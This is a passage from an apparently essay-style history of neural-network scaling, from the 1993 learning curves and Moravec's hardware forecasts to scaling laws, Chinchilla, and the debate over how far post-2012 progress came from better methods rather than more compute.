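Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, two of the people behind the 1993 curves, disagreed about the future of neural networks. Jackel headed the Bell Labs group, and Vapnik was the leading proponent of support vector machines. The group also included LeCun, Bengio and Cortes, according to *Data Mining History* (Guyon, 2016), a memoir by a colleague who helped invent the modern form of support vector machines at Bell Labs.

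Hinton described a bet between Jackel and Vapnik in his 2012 lecture. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but he would still win if he found the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

Hinton concluded that both men were wrong. No such theory had arrived by 2000, and people were still training big networks with backpropagation in 2005. He thought the real limit was practical, because computers and datasets were too small. In their wagers, Jackel and Vapnik had both assumed that theory would decide the matter. Researchers still lack an agreed theory, but companies have spent heavily on scaling anyway.

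Vapnik's forecast was more reasonable than it looks. By the late 1990s, according to Hinton, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. Those who kept using it were mainly psychologists and firms with practical tasks such as detecting credit-card fraud.

### Moravec's forecast from hardware, 1998

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, cared much less about theory. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve at about the pace at which their researchers get faster machines. He then estimated how fast a machine would have to be:

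1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec extrapolated the trend in the price of computing since 1900 and expected $1,000 machines of that power in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations per second and cost about $1,600 at launch, although its operations and Moravec's instructions aren't quite the same unit.

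Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, also offered an explanation for AI's slow progress until then. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, while a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence, but their budgets then shrank and the number of groups grew. One MIPS cost $100,000 in a Digital VAX of the early 1980s, $10,000 in a Sun workstation a few years later and $1,000 in a personal computer in 1990. As prices fell, AI groups bought computers for more people instead of faster computers. Moravec contrasts this with computer chess, where big companies lent their best machines and programs improved steadily. From 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

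Slow computers only partly explain the training failures of those years. In Glorot and Bengio's 2010 test, a five-layer sigmoid network learned almost nothing from 50 million images. Such a network has about 5 million weights, so one run takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. At one instruction per operation, that is 48 years at 1 MIPS, or five weeks at the 500 MIPS of 1998. Before 1990, nobody in an ordinary AI laboratory could have run the experiment that so clearly exposed the problem with badly scaled starting weights. By 1998 a patient group could have, but most researchers kept using such weights for another decade.

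Moravec's argument did not allow for the possibility that a large program might fail to learn. He expected learning to replace hand-written rules as machines grew, and he pointed to character recognition, where that had already happened. He foresaw the importance of scale but not the method that would succeed, since he thought more specialised designs than neural networks were much better for robots.

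Moravec's old adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held the opposite view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy writing that existing computers were enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections to Moravec's argument in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). One was about selection. Progress in chess, vision and speech did track computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they seemed limited by computing power. They chose problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, where progress need not follow hardware at all. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake, since most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous computation and enormous knowledge. His reply rests on conviction,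 not on any measurement of the fields Hanson had in mind.

Hanson's other objection was that if computing power sets the pace, funders should fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec calculated that if the cost of computing halved every year, 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations would get human-level hardware in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would get it in year 14, but he didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error by then. So even the strongest believer in hardware thought that having too few researchers would slow progress, because they would have too few ideas, or at least too few lucky accidents.

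### A billion words, 2001 to 2009

Moravec had no curve that linked computing power to accuracy. Language researchers came closer to one, because text was becoming plentiful. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, were trying to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Before designing a better algorithm, they tested how existing ones performed when trained on far more text.

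Their task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Edited text already contains the right word, so no one had to label the examples by hand. They trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. All four methods were still becoming more accurate at a billion words.

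Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 per cent with a million words of training text to 98.8 per cent with a billion. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. If the error rates followed a power law with no floor, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09. Both are well below the ½ to 1 that theory suggested in 1993, and close to the exponents others later measured for language.

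They also found that letting several learners vote helped when there was little text, added almost nothing beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. They urged researchers to spend less effort comparing techniques on small collections and more building large ones.

But most language tasks don't come with free labels, as they admitted. When they let their own classifiers label the extra text, accuracy on "then" and "than" peaked at 97.2 per cent with 100 million words and fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply from 2002, reported that even a billion words didn't give stable frequencies for some individual words.

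In 2009 *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued from Google's experience that simple models with a lot of data tend to beat elaborate models with less, and that some tasks become feasible only once the amount of data passes a threshold. The essay was influential, but it did not plot how performance changed with the amount of data. Its examples also gave no reason to prefer deep networks to simple counting methods.

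Large datasets remained unusual in image recognition for years afterwards. *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Gupta, 2017) observed that networks had grown to 101 layers since AlexNet while the available datasets had not kept up.

### Fifty years of GPU time at Baidu, 2017

Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu made the first broad measurement of scaling in deep networks. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained leading networks for four kinds of task on subsets of the data, roughly doubling the subset each time until the largest was a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they also searched for the network size that performed best. The work took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many processors.

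The error on every task fell as a power of the amount of data. The last column below gives the increase in data that would halve the error if the curve continued with no lower limit.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling, by character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
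| Language modelling, by word | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

Growing the network along with the data gave a different result from the one Cortes and colleagues had described. Baidu's speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million weights at about 860 hours. Each network's error has a floor, but a larger network has a lower one, so error keeps falling as network and data grow together.

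The more surprising result was that better designs didn't change the exponent. As the data grew, two quite different recurrent networks for predicting words improved at almost exactly the same rate. For predicting characters, training with Adam instead of plain gradient descent lowered the loss by about 5 per cent but left the exponent nearly the same. With an exponent of 0.094, a 5 per cent cut in loss matches the gain from training on about 1.7 times as much data, whatever the size of the dataset.

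If that held in general, the benefit of a method would not depend on scale. Researchers could also compare designs on small datasets and trust the ranking at large ones, as Hestness and colleagues concluded, despite the 1993 warning that curves can cross. The conclusion and the warning are compatible, because curves for networks of fixed size cross when their error floors differ, whereas Baidu's networks grew with the data. But Baidu compared only a few recent designs that all worked. Later measurements, including those on normalisation in transformers, found that rankings do depend on size.

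The power law that Hestness and colleagues found described networks whose training was already set up well. In their experiments, networks with poor starting weights or poor optimiser settings hit an "accuracy cliff" and did no better than guessing, even with enough data to be on the power law. Larger networks were also harder to train, and when their error rose above the power law's prediction, Hestness and colleagues retuned the settings, which usually closed much of the gap.

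They explained the commercial implications, writing that the search for better designs often depends on "unreliable epiphany" and that adding data and compute was a lower-risk complement. KDnuggets told practitioners in *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018) that the findings might affect company strategies.

### From a curve to a budget, 2020 to 2022

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied scaling in language models over a far wider range than Baidu had in its work on four fields. Their transformers had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also wrote the law in terms of compute, so anyone could estimate the gain from a larger run before buying the chips.

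Sutskever could call scaling "very low-risk" when he spoke to Patel because spending more brings a predictable improvement as long as the known curve continues.

The improvement was in loss, though, which is not something a company can sell. Two other things made scaling worth the money. Predicting text needs no labels, so far more training data was available than for translation or speech. Kaplan and colleagues also found that when loss fell on their own web text, it fell roughly in parallel on books, Wikipedia and other kinds of writing, so one large run could serve many purposes. GPT-3 then showed that a model built this way could do useful things.

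The details were riskier. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new compute into larger models, and for two years the field largely did so. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested that advice on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found with three separate fitting methods that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The compute figures below are estimates that assume six FLOP per parameter per token.

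| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla beat the other three models on a large range of tasks, even though one of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, used almost 50% more compute. Companies had relied on a law measured mostly on models with under 100 million parameters to build models a thousand times larger. The law correctly predicted that bigger runs would do better, but it was wrong about how to divide the compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the same reason for their study as Cortes and colleagues had in 1993, that it is usually feasible to train the largest model only once.

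### How fast training compute grew

As far as the estimates show, the growth of training compute didn't speed up after 2020, as it should have if scaling laws set off the boom. LeCun's 1989 digit network took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to train, AlexNet about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ and GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³. Training compute therefore doubled about every twelve months from 1989 to 2012, and about every five months from 2012 to 2020.

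Three famous models are a poor sample. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues assembled a much larger one in 2022 and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months afterwards. They also found that, from late 2015, large companies produced a separate class of models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. Epoch AI, the research group that Sevilla directs, later estimated that training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024, doubling every five or six months. It estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, which fits the same pace.

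The rapid growth began when deep networks started to work, about eight years before Kaplan and colleagues published. Continuing it then became much more expensive. In 2012 a fourfold increase meant buying a few more gaming graphics cards. From GPT-3 onwards it meant data centres, and later a noticeable share of the spending of the world's largest companies. This made a formula for estimating the return much more valuable. The scaling laws probably kept the trend going past the size at which firms would otherwise have hesitated, though we can't know what firms would have done without them.

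### Prestige, budgets and memory

Historians of the field often give social reasons for the long delay, such as the prestige of support vector machines. As Hinton concedes, these took less skill to use than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. Those were good reasons to prefer them on the datasets of the 1990s. Their prestige probably explains why so few people were training deep networks when faster machines arrived, but it explains the neglect of scale itself less well. The Bell Labs researchers worked on both methods, and LeCun, Bengio and colleagues, including Vapnik and Cortes, already complained in the abstract *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition* that few algorithms could cope with very large numbers of examples.

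Small budgets mattered more, at least in universities. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec estimated that all the money spent on AI over decades wouldn't have bought and maintained one serious supercomputer. Cheaper special-purpose machines were disappointing. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical trying to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop workstation gave 20.

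Microsoft in 2001 and Google in 2009 had the text and the computers to scale further, so a lack of resources can't be why they didn't. Their methods used a billion words to get better at one narrow job at a time, so each further tenfold increase in text would bring only a slight improvement in a tool such as a grammar checker.

Earlier disappointments also shaped researchers' habits. Machine translation and reasoning programs had underperformed by 1960, and support fell sharply around 1970. Moravec thought researchers stayed with 1-MIPS machines partly out of habit and partly because they still believed such machines should have been enough. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981, dropped it when it did poorly on the first problem they tried, and returned to it only in 1985.

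## Since 2012, can better methods be told apart from more computing power?

From 2012, researchers improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time. The leading language models of 2023 used roughly a million times the compute of those of 2014 and also had better designs, so comparing their results doesn't show how much each change contributed. Researchers have tried to separate the two by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. This separates them clearly only if the saving is the same at every scale.

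### Compute-equivalent gain

A method's compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's for the same result. Whether it stays the same at other scales depends on the two methods' scaling laws. Let the old method's loss above the floor be k·C^(−b) and the new method's k′·C′^(−b′). They reach the same loss when

k·C^(−b) = k′·C′^(−b′)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

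gain = C/C′ = (k/k′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If the new method has the steeper curve (b′ greater than b), the gain grows with C as long as both laws hold. Here C is the old method's compute. The earlier example used the new method's compute instead, which makes the power b′/b − 1, so raising the exponent from 0.10 to 0.12 gave a gain of C^0.2.

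Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.06, b′ is 0.08 and the two methods do equally well with one unit of compute. The gain is then C^0.25.

| Loss above the floor | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.58 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 100 million | 1 million | 100 |
| 0.19 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |

The gain over the old method rises from 10 to 1,000 between the second row and the last, although neither method changes. If firms using the new method quadrupled their compute every year, a researcher who kept comparing their models with the old method would measure progress of about 59 per cent a year, all of it due to spending on compute.

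*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the same problem. Forecasters usually assume that capability equals methods times compute, and they estimate the quality of methods by dividing capability by compute. Suppose instead that capability equals compute times the smaller of methods and compute. Once methods exceed compute, dividing capability by compute gives the amount of compute, so forecasters would mistake growth in compute for better methods. If compute then stopped growing, capability would stop growing too, however much methods improved.

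### Estimates for images and for language

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained published image networks and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper chips, would have brought only an 11-fold gain over the same period. Most of the saving came from EfficientNet needing 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass also took half as many operations.

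The 44× gain is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet improved very little in the last 28 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping it at 62 would have cut the gain to 30×. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised the measured gains of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. Some of the gain also came from matching a network's size to the target accuracy. Shrinking a 50-layer residual network to suit AlexNet's modest accuracy alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.1.

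Raising the accuracy target changes the answer much more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for 60 per cent top-1 accuracy halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 6.7 months for 80 per cent and every 0.67 months for 88 per cent. Taken literally, that last rate would be a gain of about 250,000× a year. Only the newest networks came near 88 per cent, so the figure means little by itself, but steeper curves would produce this pattern of larger gains at harder targets.

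Hernandez and Brown estimated that "effective" compute had grown 7.5 million times. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute used by the largest training runs by the 25-fold gain in efficiency achieved by 2018, measured at AlexNet's level of performance. This assumes that the efficiency gain holds at all scales.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language. It fits the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to published results for about 230 models, with the added assumption that better methods increase a model's effective size and effective data by a fixed percentage every year. On this basis, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a gain of about 22,000×.

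No pair of models in their collection showed a gain of even 10,000×. They call the extrapolation naive and warn that it ignores the possibility that gains depend on scale. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which implies a gain over nine years of between about 190× and 17 million×. Versions of the formula that let the exponents change over time fitted nearly as well as the one they chose, so the historical record isn't enough to tell whether better methods shifted the curve or made it steeper.

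Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in prediction between methods and compute. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. If a new method adds 2 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, its share is 6. The averaging gives a single answer only by splitting the interaction between the two factors. Methods account for 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, and 7 per cent from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Overall, compute accounts for 60 to 95 per cent.

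Other work suggests that the estimated rate of progress may itself be far off. Ho and colleagues in effect assumed that everyone has equally good methods at any given date. If researchers with better methods tended to train on less data, the fit would understate how much data helps and credit the difference to methods, as Parker Whitfill shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Experiments that hold the method fixed do find that data helps more than the fit implies, and a first estimate from that gap puts the rate about nine times too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured capability on many tests instead of loss and also got very wide ranges. It had too few models to check whether gains depend on scale, which takes controlled experiments.

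### The Transformer

The largest single change in the period was the Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced for translation in 2017. An LSTM, like any recurrent network, reads text one token at a time, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 successive steps. The Transformer has no recurrent loop. Each of its layers connects every token directly to all the tokens before it, through an operation called self-attention:

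1. Each token is a list of numbers at this point. The layer multiplies the list by three learned tables of weights, which gives a query, a key and a value.
2. The layer scores each earlier token, and the current token itself, by multiplying the current token's query with the other token's key, number by number, and adding up the products. It divides the score by √d, where d is the length of the query.
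3. It turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It averages the values using these shares, and the result is the token's new content.

Without the division by √d, queries with many dimensions would produce very large scores, and the attention shares would saturate like the units in early sigmoid networks. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately, and both operations have residual connections and normalisation. A Transformer with many layers would therefore be hard to train without these fixes for deep networks.

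Self-attention requires a lot of computation. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each layer scores about 500,000 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the text's length. But a layer can score all the pairs at the same time, which suits a GPU. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, regard this as the Transformer's main advantage. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure this advantage, because it counts operations the same way whether a chip performs them in parallel or one after another.

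Even so, the Transformer saves a lot of compute. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. Sanderson and colleagues estimate it at 20× to 50×, based on translation results from 2017. The best earlier model for English to French used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the smaller Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Their upper figure compares the larger Transformer with an average of several older networks. Averaging networks takes a lot of compute for the accuracy it adds, so this comparison overstates the Transformer's gain.

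### Where the language gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000× by experiment. They have since revised their results, and the figures here are from the revised version. Some commentary still quotes totals above 20,000× from the first version.

They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. For each replacement, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, at which the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 0.5 per cent.

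| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position codes (which tell the model the order of the tokens) | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU units | 1.17 |
| Best instead of worst learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains can't simply be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer with an early type of unit, normalisation, position code and schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern version needed only 1.33 times less compute than the Retro one. An old part apparently does worse in a new design than among other old parts, so removing modern parts one at a time overstates what each contributes. The full gain from an LSTM to the modern Transformer was 7.9×, compared with 21.7× from multiplying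 the separate gains. Rough published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) raise the total to about 76×, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

They next varied the scale, training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rates for each type and fitted a power law to the best results. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was the same 7.9×. At a loss of 4.4, a harder target, it was 29×. Given the two exponents, the formula for the gain predicts almost exactly this rise.

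Most of the other changes barely altered the slope. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, though across a 100,000-fold increase in compute the difference would add a factor of about 1.6. Transformers trained with plain gradient descent had nearly the same slope as those trained with AdamW, which agrees with what Baidu's researchers found for recurrent networks in 2017.

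Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM there is 3,360×, and it has three parts:

- **The Transformer:** 352×, for a Transformer that divides its compute between size and data as Kaplan and colleagues advised.
- **Rebalancing:** 3.7×, from switching to the division that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022.
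- **Everything else:** 2.6×, from changes that help equally at every scale.

The first two parts depend on scale and multiply to about 1,300×. Measured in logarithms, so that the shares of the parts add up, they account for 88 per cent of the total 3,360×. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives only about 20×, less than the 32× expected from ten years of Moore's law.

The rebalancing is an odd kind of progress, because it mostly corrected a mistake in an earlier scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues also had to assume that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

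Their results also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues on these grounds that Epoch AI's eight-month halving time repeatedly counts a single switch to the Transformer as compute grows. The post's guess is that all the other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to about 10×.

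### How far the extrapolation holds

The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is more than 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the difference between the two exponents. When they changed that difference by 25 per cent either way and kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the fitted coefficients instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

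The weakest part of the evidence is probably the LSTM's tuning. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, and Porian and colleagues showed that correcting the warm-up and optimiser settings can change a scaling exponent considerably. Hardly anyone has done the same work for LSTMs at scale. Gundlach and colleagues used one LSTM layer, after finding that two did worse, and cut off the learning signal after 32 steps. They concede that a much more thorough search might find better scaling for LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long considered plain gradient descent far worse than Adam for Transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap.

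Other considerations suggest the estimate may be too low. The training texts were 128 tokens long, and the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks probably grows with longer texts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) also disputes the constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts designs. One study it cites estimates the gain at 7× with 10²² FLOP and another at 20× with 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

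The evidence that the Transformer's gain grows with scale is much stronger than the estimate of how large that gain was in 2023. The growth appears within the measured range, and a 2021 study of speech recognition also found steeper scaling curves for Transformers than for LSTMs. So a large share of the apparently steady improvement in methods from 2017 onwards probably depended on growing compute. It also depended on the Transformer, since by these fits the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute for the same result.

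### Recipes that never train

A gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a target divided by the compute the new method needs, so it is undefined if the old method never gets there. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this happens wherever a method's performance levels off. Hernandez and Brown ran into the problem when they tried to measure the value of batch normalisation in ShuffleNet, an efficient image network from 2017. They couldn't get the network to learn without normalisation, and suspected that it would have needed careful starting weights.

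Most of the breakthroughs before 2012, and several after, made it possible to train networks that had previously failed to train. The Inception network with sigmoid units never did better than guessing, and the 30-layer network with the older starting weights stalled completely. The gain from fixing such a failure isn't finite, so it can't be included in an average or trend. Ho and colleagues could only collect successfully trained, published models, so their estimate starts from methods that already worked.

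But a researcher whose 30-layer network fails to learn can train a 14-layer one instead, so the fair comparison is with the best network the old recipe could produce given more compute. That comparison would give a finite estimate of the compute saved, as long as the old recipe's error kept falling as compute grew. Hernandez and Brown say that scaling laws could supply such estimates, but they didn't attempt one for AlexNet because it was harder to do. They believe that the gains made before a capability first appears are usually much larger than the later ones, perhaps 100× or more. For example, they suggest that enlarging DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more.

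The measure also misses less dramatic problems of trainability. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes with small gains, such as newer forms of normalisation and better learning-rate schedules, make training noticeably more stable. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent and batches of more than 128 examples. An improvement that prevents a run from failing may save a whole run's compute, but it looks like a gain of 1.1× in a comparison of successful runs.

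### Better data

None of the experiments so far varied the training text, because changing the text changes what the loss measures. In September 2026 Patel and Jerry Han avoided this problem by testing what the models could do. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to OLMo 2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier filtered from a far larger web crawl. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

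With 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute saving of 12.0×, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×. Patel and Han report that the two effects on test scores mostly add up, so a good recipe doesn't need a particular text to work. Multiplying the two compute savings would give 44×, but the combined saving they measured was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years.

They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. They think this work mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing exploding gradients, exhausted memory and other failures that appear as runs grow. Their own version of the GPT-3 recipe suffered gradient spikes on one of the texts. On this view, researchers have to make models trainable again at each new scale, and a test with 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of that work.

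The gain from better data may also shrink as models grow. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. Large models can learn from ordinary text, and strict filtering leaves too little of it for them. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was low but helped less as compute rose, until unfiltered text worked best. If that is right, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale while the advantage of filtered text shrinks, and a forecaster who adds up gains measured at one scale will get both wrong at other scales.

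Several kinds of progress have made GPT-2 cheaper to reproduce. Karpathy's nanochat project matched its performance for $73, while the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6×), learning algorithms (5×), software that uses the hardware better (2.5×), and better data (8×). This split is a guess that fits the total, but it is consistent with Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than the recipe at this size.

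### How much compute a discovery takes

A method can need large machines to show its full value and still take little compute to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of every training run in the paper that introduced it. Half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2. Nine took almost none because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although some of those required many chips at once to test.

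However, among the innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. At that pace, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what was used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out failed experiments, and only some of the ideas were tested at large scale. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute may use more than they need, so the trend doesn't prove that finding new ideas now requires more compute.

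Sutskever argued in his conversation with Patel that a company needs the most compute to build the best system, but not to prove an idea. He said that AlexNet took two GPUs and that the Transformer took 8 to 64 GPUs of 2017, which would be about two of today's. The published record supports him. AlexNet did train on two gaming cards. According to Barnett, the Transformer paper describes a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and he estimates that all the paper's experiments together took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That machine was less than a tenth as fast as one H100, the chip Barnett uses for comparison, so Sutskever's figure of two of today's GPUs is, if anything, too high.

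Patel objected that the Transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that everyone adopted it because other researchers validated it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer and which would fail, without the compute of the leading laboratories. Sutskever answered that the company had raised $3 billion and that its rivals spend much of their larger budgets on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that OpenAI alone was estimated to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

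Gundlach's curves help reconcile the two positions. On these curves, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 77× at 2017 compute levels, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20× to 50× at that scale. A gain of that size is obvious on eight chips, even with imperfect tuning. The gain is much smaller with less compute. If the two fitted lines continue downwards, which is as uncertain as continuing them upwards, they meet at around 10¹³ FLOP, several times the compute of the 1997 LSTM experiment, so a Transformer would probably have shown no advantage on the machines of that time.

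Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models at two sizes, with and without several later innovations. Methods that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Methods they expected to help only with more compute made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about the same, so a laboratory that tested only at the smaller size would have dropped them. Forethought concludes that larger experiments make such methods easier to recognise, because the gains are then large enough to notice even with poor tuning.

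## Has the same order, first a working recipe and then scale, been seen again?

Since 2020 the order has sometimes held and sometimes reversed. With reasoning models, researchers first found a training method that worked, and companies multiplied its compute within about a year. In pre-training, companies already had a recipe and scaled it up until it stopped working, so they tended to attempt each new size before finding a recipe that worked at that size.

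### Why larger models become unstable

Teams training large Transformers have often found that settings that work in a small model make a bigger one diverge. The variance rule for starting weights doesn't prevent this, because it describes a network before training. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out what happens after the first step.

Their simplest example is a network with one input x, n hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight U of size about 1 and an outgoing weight V of size about 1/√n. The output is x times the sum of the n products V·U. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is about 1 at any width. One training step then adds a multiple θ of each U to the matching V, and the output gains the term

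θ × (U₁² + U₂² + … + U_n²) × x ≈ θ × n × x

Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel. With 256 hidden units the step moves the output by about 256θ, and with 8,192 units by about 8,192θ. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is far too high for the wide one.

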